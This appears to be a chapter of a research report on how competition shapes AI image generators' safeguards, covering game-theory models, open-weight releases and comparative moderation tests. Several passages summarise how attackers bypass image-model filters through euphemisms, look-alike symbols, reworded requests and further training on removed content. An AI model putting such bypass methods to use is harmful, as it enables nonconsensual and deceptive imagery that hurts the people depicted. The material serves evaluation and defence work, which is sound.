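If B is careful, A earns 40 by being careful and 65 − L by being loose. If B is loose, A earns 25 by being careful and 50 − L by being loose. In both cases, being loose saves A 10 on safeguards and adds 15 in sales, so A earns more by being loose whenever L is below 25, whatever B does.

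If L is 20, both companies go loose and earn 30 each, although they would have earned 40 each if both had been careful. Neither can fix this alone, because a company that goes back to being careful while its rival stays loose earns only 25. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises for any L between 10 and 25. Companies in this position have a selfish reason to welcome a rule that requires both to be careful.

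If L is only 4, both companies choose weak safeguards and earn 46 each, more than the 40 they would earn by being careful, so they face no dilemma and have no reason to want a rule. The suffering of the people in the fake pictures affects the companies' choices only by raising L. If each release did 60 worth of harm to these people, the two companies together would gain 12 from weak safeguards while outsiders lost 120. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield expect companies to spend too little on preventing harm to people who are neither their customers nor able to make them pay. Image generators are a clear case, because the person in a fake nude has usually never used the product.

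The game would be a poor guide if customers rarely moved to looser generators, or if companies stayed careful for years when L was obviously small. It also implies that a company ignores what its rival does, and there is some evidence against that. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) paired participants for a race in which they repeatedly chose between "safe" and "unsafe" development. A safe choice moved a player one step, while an unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices also raised a player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

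The researchers had predicted that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful. But the 60% and 90% groups chose the unsafe option about equally often, and a separate measure of people's taste for risk didn't predict their choices either. In unplanned analyses, participants were more likely to choose the unsafe option just after their opponent had done so, and when they had fallen behind. These patterns need to be tested in a second experiment because the researchers found them after their prediction failed, and the players risked only their own winnings. Still, the result suggests that decision-makers pay more attention to their rivals than the two-company game allows for.

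### Newcomers have less to lose

The game also gives both companies the same penalty. Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Safety vs. Performance*, argue that a newcomer usually faces a smaller one, because the public and regulators watch it less closely than an established company. They analyze two companies that train simple statistical models to serve two partly conflicting goals, performance and safety. Each company must keep its safety violations below a limit to avoid damage to its reputation, and the newcomer's limit is higher. The newcomer can then outperform the established company with much less data, and needs only a finite amount even if the established company has unlimited data. It needs more data as the two limits get closer.

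The same idea applies in the two-company game. Suppose the leader would lose 30 from a loose release and the follower only 12. The follower then chooses a loose release whatever the leader does. With a loose follower, the leader earns 25 by staying strict and would earn 20 by going loose, so it stays strict. The market settles with a strict leader and a loose follower, much as in 2022, when Google held Imagen back and a start-up published Stable Diffusion.

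Jagadeesan and colleagues assume that newcomers attract less scrutiny but do not measure whether they do. Elon Musk's xAI, a famous and closely watched company, later released Grok with loose safeguards, which counts against this explanation. In their model, holding newcomers to the same standard as leaders also makes it harder for newcomers to compete, which is awkward for regulators.

### A race with one winner

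*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI, though Armstrong and his colleagues thought the model could apply to other technology races. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team, where *e* is the enmity between them. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. When µ is large, capability matters more than skipping precautions.

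Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth *e* more than losing if the project succeeds, which happens with probability *s*, so the cut brings a gain of ε·*e*·*s*/µ. It also has a cost. In the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway, disaster is now more likely by ε, so the cost is ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

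*s* = µ / (*e*·*n*), or 1 if this comes to more than 1

The number of teams is in the denominator, so more competitors mean less safety. A team in a crowded field will probably lose anyway and so has little to lose by taking a risk, while the gain from cutting corners is as large as before. The formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 2 and *e* is 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
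|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised that disaster became more likely in their model when teams knew more about each other's capabilities. If every team knows where it stands, the best team keeps only as much safety as its lead allows, so a team that is barely ahead takes almost no precautions. Adding teams sometimes lowers the risk. When teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal (µ = 10), the chance of disaster falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely wins against more rivals.

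Later models support the first result more than the second. According to *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, splitting an industry's fixed resources among more firms shifts them from safety to speed. But *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), which models states racing for a dangerous military technology, finds that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless a small lead nearly decides the race, because rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less. Small leads have not decided the market for image generators, where OpenAI and Midjourney sold their products at the same time. Openness about capabilities therefore probably does less harm there than Armstrong and colleagues' table suggests.

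Their model fits image generators badly partly because it assumes a single winner. Several companies can make money at once, and a company that comes third can catch up with its next version, so the pressure to be first is weaker than in the model.

The model's assumption about disasters fits image generators even worse, and this error runs in the opposite direction, because it understates the incentive to cut safety. In the model, a disaster ruins the team that caused it along with everyone else, and this is the only reason any team takes precautions. A fake nude harms the person depicted, but the company that made the generator carries on. If a disaster did the winner no harm, a safety cut would have no downside in the calculation above, and every team would cut its safety to zero.

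*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a fixed speed. If the leading firm's technology gets ahead of the safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When that risk is high enough, purely selfish firms hold back without government intervention. When it is low, they race, and in between, either can happen. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide what they have built, because a firm can gain a larger lead before its rival reacts. Individual fake images hardly threaten every company's survival, so image generators belong at the low-risk end, where shared danger gives companies no reason to slow down.

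Google's conduct in 2022 counts against Armstrong and colleagues' model. Google was slightly ahead of OpenAI by its own tests, and under the model a team with a narrow lead cuts nearly all its precautions, but Google released nothing. The model leaves out Google's search and advertising businesses, which a scandal could have hurt. If safeguards improved as the market became more crowded, that would be further evidence against the model.

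Evidence that followers wait and learn from others would also weaken the argument that competition leads to poorer safeguards. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can make firms release too early, especially if their technologies are alike, but can also make them delay so they can learn from a rival's release at no cost. A follower that waited to see how people abused DALL·E 2 could have launched with better filters than OpenAI had at the start.

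### One careless developer is enough

A bad outcome can happen even when everyone means well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several people who all want what is best for everyone, and who can each take a step that affects all the others. Each independently judges whether the step would do more good than harm, and acts on that judgement. If the step is harmful, most of them will probably see this, but one person's mistake is enough for it to be taken. The most optimistic person therefore decides for the whole group. The paper's example is Thomas Austin, a landowner who had a dozen or two rabbits sent from England to Australia in 1859. Many others could have done the same but had not, and the rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

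The arithmetic is short. If each of *N* developers has a probability *p* of releasing a model without safeguards, the chance that none of them does is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance that at least one does is:

P = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If each of ten developers independently has a 10% chance of choosing weaker safeguards, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. With twenty developers, it is 88%. Halving each developer's chance to 5% still leaves a 40% chance for a group of ten. To get the group's chance below 10%, each developer's chance would have to be about 1%.

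The curse applies most clearly to open weights, because nobody can withdraw them after release. The formula is valid only if developers make their mistakes independently, but they read the same papers, hire one another's staff and watch one another's launches. If all ten always made the same decision, the chance of a careless release would be 10%, the same as for one developer, so 65% is probably too high for a group that shares information and overlooks the same risks.

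Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should defer to the group, which they could do by discussing the matter, voting, or imagining how a vote among those able to act would go. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop recombinant DNA research, which joins genetic material from different organisms, until they had discussed its safety. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines.

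Mostaque would presumably have lost a vote among developers in August 2022 on releasing Stable Diffusion's weights, since OpenAI, Google and Midjourney all kept theirs private. But they may have done so partly to protect their businesses. A vote among companies on whether a rival should be allowed to give away a competing product is not a fair test of the common good, and it would have excluded the people depicted in the fakes.

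The theory has drawn two kinds of criticism. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much historical progress came from mavericks who defied their contemporaries, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this point against their theory. If Stable Diffusion did more good than harm, as Mostaque believed, then by releasing it he corrected the excessive caution of others and there was no curse. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues, more narrowly, that people who know about the problem will act more cautiously. In one example, Bostrom and colleagues had calculated that if two people can act, each should do so only if the step's estimated benefit exceeds zero by about half the size of a typical error in such estimates. If four people can act, the margin should be a whole typical error. A developer following this advice would have wanted much stronger evidence of benefit than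 a hunch that 99% of users meant well.

If careless releases kept coming from the companies with the most to gain from them, the curse would be the wrong explanation. Errors of judgement should occur at rich and poor companies alike, so that pattern would point to the two-company game instead.

### What makes weak safeguards expensive

In the two-company game, a company is careful when L exceeds the cost of safeguards plus the sales it can take from its rival. A higher L, cheaper safeguards, or fewer sales to take therefore favour safeguards.

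A company with other products to sell has the most to lose from damage to its brand, because a scandal over its image generator can hurt an office suite or a search engine that earns far more. Advertisers can put similar pressure on a social network that owns a generator, since their advertisements may appear next to its pictures. Business customers can also limit the sales that a company with weak safeguards takes from its competitors, because a publisher or an advertising agency may prefer a generator that won't embarrass it.

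All three protect strangers less well than they protect customers. An agency wants a tool that won't put something obscene in its own campaign, but it has little reason to care what a teenager does with the same tool at home. Askell and colleagues add that customers can reward safety only if they can judge it, and few can judge a complicated AI system.

App stores and payment companies have more direct power, because they can cut off a company's customers or its income. In January 2026 Apple privately warned xAI that it would remove the Grok app unless the company stopped it producing sexualised deepfakes, according to a letter to US senators described in MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* (2026). The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* reported that Apple rejected the first fix and accepted a second. Removal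 is a strong penalty for a product that people use mainly on their phones. But Apple made the threat in private, so it couldn't deter other developers at the time.

The best-documented case of payment pressure is Civitai, a website for sharing image models, many of them altered versions of Stable Diffusion. Users could generate images there with an on-site currency called Buzz. From 23 May 2025 they could no longer buy Buzz or start memberships by credit card, because the site had lost its card processor, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. The same month, Civitai banned models designed to reproduce real people's likenesses. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reported that the site blamed payment processors and new American and European rules. Civitai had tolerated such models for years, so the pressure clearly led it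 to change its policy.

The models remained available because users downloaded more than 5,000 of them and uploaded them to Hugging Face, a much larger site for sharing AI models, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Payment companies are also inconsistent. 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work, But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn* describes how Stripe refused to serve people who worked in the adult industry while processing payments for sites that produced non-consensual AI pornography.

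Mastercard's *Clarifying recent headlines on gaming content* (2025) describes a rule that may explain some of this. The company allows every lawful purchase on its network and requires merchants to have controls against unlawful ones. Under such a rule, pressure from payment companies mostly follows the law. A new law against some kind of image therefore raises L both through the courts and through payment companies, which can act much faster than a court.

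A leader can also make safeguards cheaper for everyone else. Stability AI cleaned the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0 with a filter that LAION had already built. If published methods cut the cost of safeguards in the two-company game from 10 to 2, the penalty needed to keep both companies careful falls from 25 to 17. If better filters also refuse fewer harmless requests, so that the company with weaker safeguards takes only 5 in sales instead of 15, it falls to 7. This is a good reason not to keep safeguards secret, as OpenAI did with the "advanced techniques" that stopped DALL·E 2 from imitating real faces. Publishing a filter's details can help people evade it, but publishing the test results and the training method reveals less.

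These pressures would look weak if companies changed nothing after losing access to payment services or app stores, or if competitors didn't install cheap, effective filters once they became available.

### When companies can hold back together

Askell and colleagues treat safety as a problem of cooperation, in which a company cooperates by developing responsibly and defects by failing to. Let *p* be the probability that the other company cooperates. Cooperating is then worth *p*·*a* + (1 − *p*)·*b*, where *a* is the payoff when both cooperate and *b* the payoff from cooperating alone. Defecting is worth *p*·*c* + (1 − *p*)·*d*, where *c* is the payoff from defecting alone and *d* the payoff when both defect. A company should cooperate when the first sum is larger. Each of the five quantities gives a condition that makes cooperation more likely:

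| Condition | Meaning | How it might arise with image generators |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | *p* is high | Outside tests show that a rival's filters work |
| Shared upside | *a* is high | Schools and businesses buy once the whole product type has a good name |
| Low exposure | *b* is not too low | Strict filters rarely refuse harmless requests, so few customers leave |
| Low advantage | *c* is low | App stores remove loose apps |
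| Shared downside | *d* is low | A scandal at one company brings strict rules for all |

In the two-company game with L = 20, a company gets 40 if both are careful (*a*), 25 if only it is careful (*b*), 45 if only its rival is careful (*c*) and 30 if neither is (*d*). Going loose is therefore worth 5 more than staying careful, even if the rival is certain to be careful. For both to stay careful, either L has to rise by more than 5 or the companies have to compete repeatedly. Suppose each stays careful until the other goes loose, and then goes loose for good. A company that goes loose first gains 5 once and loses 10 in every later round, so it is better off staying careful if it values next year's profit at least a third as highly as this year's. Most companies do, so repeated competition can in principle keep both careful.

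The threat works only if companies notice one another's lapses, and many safeguards are invisible from outside. It is also bad for everyone else, since a company punishes its rival's carelessness by being careless itself. When L is below 10, the threat does not deter either company, because both prefer that both have loose safeguards.

Askell and colleagues admit that they simplify, since real companies are careful to varying degrees, may cut safeguards without meaning to, and may disagree about whether a rival has kept its word. Their comparison of two industries suggests that agreements need a regulator behind them. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects American nuclear plants on the industry's behalf, has a better record than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. They think this may be because a government regulator can punish nuclear companies that fall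 short. If image companies kept a voluntary agreement for years without outside checks or penalties, that would be good evidence that these conditions are too demanding.

### The race to the top

Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, has been the main advocate of the more hopeful idea that if one company shows it can be careful and still compete, customers, employees and governments will ask why others are not doing the same. Anthropic (2026) calls this a race to the top, in which companies have reasons to strengthen their safeguards. In the two-company game, the leader's example raises L for a loose follower, because a company can hardly call a safeguard impossible when its rival already has it.

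Anthropic's main example is its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which promised stricter safeguards once its models reached certain dangerous capabilities. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Some companies also built classifiers similar to Anthropic's for bioweapon requests. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, adds that such frameworks became a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

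This is decent evidence that written rules spread among the largest companies, though it comes mostly from the company whose example others supposedly followed. It also concerns catastrophic risks from language models. Rival frameworks might have appeared anyway, since OpenAI and Google had employed safety researchers for years. *Don’t rely on a race to the top* points out that pressure on companies doesn't ensure that all of them act safely, and that Meta published its framework 17 months after Anthropic. That is a long time for image generators, more than three times the gap between DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion.

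A leading lab can also become less willing to keep stricter safeguards than its competitors. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if safety measures didn't keep up. One executive said it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Anthropic kept many of its safeguards, so the race to the top hadn't reversed, but there was now a limit to what its most prominent supporter would commit to alone.

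One can test this idea by looking at dates and results. If followers strengthen their filters soon after a leader does, and before any scandal or law forces them to, the leader's example is probably the reason. If they copy the leader's policy but still produce the pictures it forbids, or act only after prosecutors and payment companies do, the pressure came from somewhere else.

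## Can safeguards survive when the model itself is given away?

If a company runs the generator on its own computers, a scandal or a lost payment processor can push it to tighten its filters overnight. A company that has published the model's weights can only make its next version safer, because the copies on users' computers stay as they were. It has to build in safeguards before release and make them hard for users to remove.

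### What each kind of release lets a developer control

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of release, from keeping a model secret to publishing everything, based on AI systems announced between 2018 and 2022.

| Release option | Example | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Google's Imagen | Everything, including whether outsiders know that the model exists |
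| Staged | OpenAI's language model GPT-2, in four sizes over nine months | Who gets access and when, with time to study misuse between stages |
| Hosted | Midjourney | Filters, monitoring and accounts, since users can only send requests and receive results |
| API (other companies' software connects to the developer's computers) | OpenAI's language model GPT-3 | The same, plus limits on the number of requests and on how far customers may adapt the model |
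| Downloadable | Meta's language model OPT-175B | The licence, and to some extent who may download |
| Fully open, including training data and code | The research group EleutherAI's language model GPT-J | Almost nothing after release |

A developer loses most of its control when it goes from offering a model through an API to letting people download it, and limiting who may download the weights helps only a little. Solaiman points out that researchers share files within their circles, and that Stable Diffusion's weights leaked 12 days after Stability AI opened its hosted test.

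The best-known image generators with downloadable weights are not fully open. Black Forest Labs, a German company whose founders include the lead researchers behind Stable Diffusion, released FLUX.2 [dev] in November 2025. Anyone who shares contact details and accepts a licence can download its weights, but the European Open Source AI Index's *FLUX* entry found no list of its training data.

A developer can also open up one product in stages. Black Forest Labs launched FLUX 3 in 2026 with limited access and no downloadable weights, according to VentureBeat's *Black Forest Labs launches FLUX 3 capable of generating images*. On 15 October the company released a smaller version, Flux 3 Image Klein, that people can download and run at home. Whatever the company's motive, this order gives a developer time to watch for misuse while the model runs on its own computers, and to correct the model before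 releasing the weights.

### Which layers stay in the download

If DALL·E 2 had been released for download, only its cleaned training data would still have offered protection, because the filters, account bans and human reviewers all require the developer to host the model. Provenance marks, which are labels, signed records or hidden watermarks showing that AI made an image, are nearly as easy to bypass. Black Forest Labs includes an example watermark in its code for FLUX.2 [dev], but users can generate images with other code.

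*MONET* (2026) describes how researchers cleaned a large open collection of training pictures. They first dropped 1.29 million pictures that were missing from a vetted edition of LAION's data. Then they ran several classifiers and deleted another 1.19 million pictures that at least one classifier had flagged. The two steps removed 2.1% of the collection and left 118.6 million pictures. The researchers concede that no filter catches everything.

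Developers usually give no details of their training data, as *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) notes, so outsiders can't compare how carefully two companies cleaned theirs. For example, *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026), which describes a new open-weight generator, covers the removal of inappropriate pictures in a single sentence about a classifier.

Developers can also change the model after its main training. Black Forest Labs gave FLUX.2 several rounds of extra training to suppress sexual images of children and nonconsensual sexual images of real people. According to the company's *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026), this cut failures in outside tests by 77% to 98%.

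Other methods edit a concept out of the weights. Park, Lee and Shim (2026), in *Keep It CALM*, compared several on an early Stable Diffusion model, using prompts that attackers had designed to produce nudity. One method, UCE, cut the success rate from 79.7% to 11.4% on one set of prompts, but only from 96.2% to 41.4% on another. Every downloaded copy includes such edits, but they are only partly effective, even before anyone tries to undo them.

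### Why further training can bring the content back

A model trained on images with the nudes filtered out still learns about bodies, skin, light and poses from pictures of swimmers, dancers and statues. Training it further to draw nudes therefore takes far fewer pictures than teaching a model to draw people from scratch.

Safety training after the main training may remove even less of a model's ability to draw certain pictures. It weakens the connection between those pictures and the requests for them, but much of the ability can stay in the weights, and a little further training can strengthen the connection again.

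Attackers can sometimes bypass a model's safeguards without training anything. *SafeGuider* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that replace explicit words with euphemisms, and others that add symbols that look harmless to a person but that the model processes much like the forbidden words. Both kinds still work on Stable Diffusion 2.1, even though Stability AI filtered its training data, so the filtering did not fully remove the model's ability to make explicit content.

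Black Forest Labs expects its changes to raise the expertise, data and computing power an abuser needs. That is plausible, but the company admits its tests could not directly measure resistance to further training. For open weights, that resistance is the most important thing to measure, because the people most determined to make such pictures are the most likely to alter the model.

### What the leading developers do and what tests find

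Black Forest Labs publishes the fullest account of its safeguards. It joined the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that fights child abuse images online, and IWF (2025) confirms that members get access to its specialised tools. Before each FLUX.2 release, the company had an outside firm, Cinder, attack the model with direct requests, disguised requests and uploaded photos, for example by asking it to undress the person shown. Over about 3,800 prompts, the FLUX.2 models had less than a tenth as many failures as other popular open-weight models, including some from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

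Black Forest Labs commissioned this test and published failure rates only relative to the worst model, Tencent's Hunyuan Image 3.0, so readers can't tell whether that model failed on 80% of the prompts or 8%.

In September 2026, safety researchers at Alibaba, a competitor, partly checked Black Forest Labs' lead by testing five open-weight generators without any filters (Wang, Li and colleagues, *InGuard*, 2026). When asked for pornography, a FLUX.2 model produced it 30.5% of the time, and the others 47.1% to 76.9% of the time. On attack prompts that other researchers had developed against older Stable Diffusion models, however, FLUX.2 failed 52.8% of the time, which was about average. Black Forest Labs' lead therefore seems real but much smaller than tenfold, at least for ordinary pornography, which Cinder did not test.

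Stability AI, whose licence for its most capable models forbids unlawful use, did poorly in an earlier test. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight open-weight models on 6,432 risky prompts and counted a failure if either of two pictures showed the risky content. Average failure rates ran from 77% for PixArt to 92% for Stable Diffusion 3. Zhang and colleagues concluded that more capable models tend to be riskier. But they had kept only prompts that worked on Stable Diffusion 3 and the first FLUX, so these two models were bound to score badly.

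The same test suggests that developers concentrate their safeguards on pornography. PixArt failed on only 21% of prompts for explicit images but on 93% of those for weapons and conflict. A developer might reasonably allow many pictures of weapons, so a high average failure rate in this test doesn't always mean serious harm.

Licences differ in the safeguards they require, even between models from the same company. The terms on Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2-dev* page require users to apply filters or review pictures by hand, and the company may contact known deployers at random to check. These terms can restrain a business that builds an app on the model, but they do little to restrain someone working alone at home. The company released the smallest FLUX.2 models, which are among the easiest to run at home, under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that permits almost any use and doesn't require filters.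 However, Cinder found the fewest failures in this lightweight family, and Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 klein base 4B* page describes the same safety training and outside testing.

Alibaba has tightened its licence for commercial reasons, and the change does not protect the people depicted in images. Its Qwen team published the weights of Qwen-Image-2.1 on 20 September 2026 but dropped the Apache 2.0 licence, as Cornelißen (2026) reported in *Modell-News*. The new licence forbids commercial resale without a separate agreement, according to Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana*. In a test by Alibaba researchers that deliberately included many risky requests, an earlier version, Qwen-Image-2512, gave safe results for only 47.7% of requests.

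### Better guards for companies that host open models

Wang and colleagues ran that test to evaluate InGuard, a set of safeguards that work inside the generator. It grades each request as harmless, risky or unsafe, using the numbers the model has already turned the request into rather than the words a prompt filter would read. It blocks unsafe requests and shifts the numbers for risky ones towards a safe picture. About halfway through the drawing, another classifier checks an estimate of the finished picture and can stop the process.

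The InGuard evaluation used 10,000 prompts, including harmless ones close to the forbidden categories. Without safeguards, 44% to 57% of requests had a safe outcome, depending on the model. InGuard raised this to between 97.9% and 98.8%, about the same as ordinary filters. Its main advantage over those filters was on harmless requests. It blocked them or changed what the picture showed in 2.6% to 4.5% of cases, compared with 9.3% to 10.6% for ordinary filters.

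InGuard doesn't change the model's weights, so it is easy to add to any of the five generators and just as easy for a home user to leave out. It is useful to companies that host open models for others because it makes careful hosting cheaper and drives away fewer customers. It covers pornography, gore and five cartoon characters, including SpongeBob, and the researchers leave hate and privacy to later work.

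Park and colleagues explain why it is hard to spare harmless requests. Many methods treat "unsafe" as a single thing to subtract from every request. To test this, they collected 30 unsafe terms in each of seven categories, such as violence and self-harm, and examined how generators represent them numerically. The categories' representations had little in common, so a narrow edit missed many unsafe terms and a broad one also damaged nearby harmless terms.

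They then trained a classifier to separate unsafe terms from harmless ones. It caught 94.5% of unseen unsafe terms and wrongly flagged only 3.4% of general harmless terms. But it also flagged 27.0% of harmless terms that were close to unsafe ones, such as those for medical emergencies, historical conflicts and combat sports. Such a safeguard would hinder a nurse or a history teacher more than someone who draws landscapes.

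Park and colleagues' own method, CALM, pairs each unsafe term with a harmless counterpart and changes only the parts of a request that lie on the unsafe side. It cut the success rate of one set of attack prompts from 79.7% to 7.6% on an early Stable Diffusion model, but only from 73.4% to 43.0% on FLUX.1. They call it one layer of protection and warn that attackers who can see its settings are harder to stop. Like InGuard, it runs separately from the model's weights, so someone running the model at home can leave it out.

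### The sites that share altered models

Most people who want an altered model download one that someone else trained, often as an adapter, a small file that changes what the original model draws. Sites such as Hugging Face and Civitai host these files, so their rules determine how easily an unskilled person can find one that undoes a developer's safeguards or reproduces a particular woman's likeness. Hugging Face lists 65 adapters for FLUX.2 [dev] and 26 retrained versions of it, most of which probably do something harmless, such as adding an art style.

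Civitai's 2025 ban on models of real people was the clearest rule of this kind, but it couldn't remove the copies that users had saved and moved to Hugging Face. Black Forest Labs says, without giving figures, that both sites continue to improve their moderation. It also sends takedown requests when it finds misuse.

Removing models from sites still deters people who won't train one themselves. Open-weight developers therefore depend on sites they don't own for part of the protection that a hosted service provides itself.

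### The case for openness

The research in this section depended on open weights because Wang and colleagues and Park and colleagues had to read and change numbers inside the generators, which a hosted service doesn't allow. Solaiman acknowledges that outsiders can send test requests to a hosted model, but they can study little else.

Open models are also cheap and private. Flux 3 Image Klein runs on some home graphics cards with only 8 gigabytes of memory, and users can keep their reference photos on their own computers, according to Clubic's *Pas besoin d'un PC de luxe... Cette IA génère des images bluffantes*. A small studio can adapt such a model to its own style without paying for each picture.

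Solaiman, who worked at Hugging Face and so had an interest in open models, puts the most emphasis on the concentration of power. If only a few rich companies hold the model weights, they decide for everyone what a generator may draw, and their views on nudity or politics may not suit people elsewhere. Their filters may also fail to tell sexual content from other nudity.

Open models give users less independence than they appear to, because only a few companies can afford to train the best ones, and those companies can stop sharing them. *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026) reported in April 2026 that Alibaba was keeping its newest image models to itself. Alibaba published weights again in September, on stricter terms. Users keep any models they have already downloaded, which protects them if a company stops sharing.

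As with Stable Diffusion in 2022, few of these benefits depend on weak safeguards, though researchers need some unguarded models to test defences on. FLUX.2 [dev] had about 320,000 downloads in a recent month despite its safeguards. But a user who finds it too strict can download a less guarded model from Tencent or Alibaba.

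## How do rival generators respond to the same requests?

People refused by one hosted generator can try another, which is easier than installing an open model. How much that helps them depends on what they want. Since 2024, several groups have sent the same requests to competing products. They found large differences in how the products handled pictures of real people, but much smaller ones for forged documents and staged scenes of election fraud. No company was the strictest in every test. OpenAI's products usually refused more requests than their rivals did, but the fakes that OpenAI's products did make were among the most convincing.

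### Four generators before the 2024 election

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), a non-profit that campaigns against online hate and disinformation, wrote 40 requests about that year's American presidential election. Half asked for Joe Biden or Donald Trump in a compromising situation, such as Trump in a jail cell, and half for apparent evidence of fraud or intimidation, such as boxes of ballots in a dumpster. The researchers sent all 40 to Midjourney, ChatGPT Plus (which used OpenAI's DALL·E 3), Microsoft's Image Creator and Stability AI's DreamStudio.

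Researchers tried plain wording first and then reworded the requests to get past the filters. A product failed on a request if either version produced a picture that matched the request and that at least two of three researchers found realistic and misleading. The four products failed in 41% of the 160 test runs.

| Share of requests that failed | Candidates (20 requests) | Voting (20 requests) | All 40 |
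|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Image Creator | 0% | 75% | 38% |
| DreamStudio | 30% | 40% | 35% |
| ChatGPT Plus | 0% | 55% | 28% |

(DreamStudio's 30% follows from its other two figures.)

Image Creator and ChatGPT Plus blocked every request about the two candidates, but Image Creator had the worst score on requests about voting. A filter for famous names can't catch a request for a picture of ballots in a dumpster, because that request names nobody.

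Midjourney was clearly the worst overall, but the ranking of the other three is unreliable. ChatGPT Plus failed on 11 requests and DreamStudio on 14, a difference that could easily be chance. DreamStudio's score also understates how weak its filters are. It rarely refused anything, but many of its pictures had obvious errors and so didn't count as realistic. A model that made better pictures with the same filters would have failed on more requests.

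ChatGPT Plus was the only product that made no realistic pictures from plainly worded requests. All 11 of its failures came after the researchers reworded their requests. It would have stopped someone who made a harmful request on a whim, but someone patient enough to reword it would have succeeded more than a quarter of the time.

In CNN's *Top AI photo generators produce misleading election-related images, study finds* (2024), the companies replied mostly by describing rules and plans. Stability AI had added an explicit ban on disinformation five days before the report came out and was still putting it into effect. Midjourney's David Holz said that updates for the election were "coming soon". Microsoft pointed to a website where candidates could report deepfakes, and OpenAI cited its work on declining requests for images of real people. The month before, Microsoft, OpenAI and more than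 a dozen other companies had signed a pledge to counter deceptive AI content about elections.

### The same 400 requests every week

In *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms' Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election*, Princeton researchers Greene, Norton and Shapiro (2025) tested what two of these companies did over the rest of the campaign. They had a language model turn each of 200 news headlines about eight politicians into two requests for a photograph, worded slightly differently. From August to November 2024 they sent all 400 requests every week to DALL·E 3, Stability AI's Stable Image Core and StarryAI, an art app that ran a modified version of an open Stable Diffusion model. Many of the requests were innocent, such as one for a senator giving a speech at a party dinner, so blocking a request was not always the right response.

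OpenAI blocked 17.0% of its 7,200 requests, Stability AI blocked 14.8% and StarryAI blocked none. Unlike Stability AI, OpenAI also replaced names with descriptions in the requests it accepted. A request for Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice president, became one for "a Caucasian male politician", and only 1% of the rewritten requests still contained a politician's name.

Stability AI also blocked almost nothing until two weeks before the election. The rate then jumped to about 64%, and to 96% for people on the presidential tickets, and stayed high until two weeks after the vote. In early November, its model had the strictest limits on politicians of the three. Four weeks at 64% average out to 14% over the 18 weeks, so they account for nearly all of the company's figure. Greene and colleagues found no clear change in its written policy that would explain the jump.

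Only three requests were blocked in every one of the 18 weeks, one by OpenAI and two by Stability AI. Two companies rarely blocked the same request in the same week, partly because OpenAI was renaming people instead of refusing. If the companies had been converging on a common standard, their decisions should have overlapped much more.

### Written rules are a poor guide to behaviour

The Center for Countering Digital Hate also compared the four products' written rules. All four banned misleading content. Midjourney, Image Creator and ChatGPT Plus also banned attempts to influence elections, and only ChatGPT Plus banned pictures of politicians. Midjourney and Image Creator therefore had the same written rules on all three points, but Midjourney failed on 65% of the requests about candidates and Image Creator failed on none. Microsoft was enforcing a limit that its published rules did not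 mention, and Midjourney did not enforce its own rules on most of these requests.

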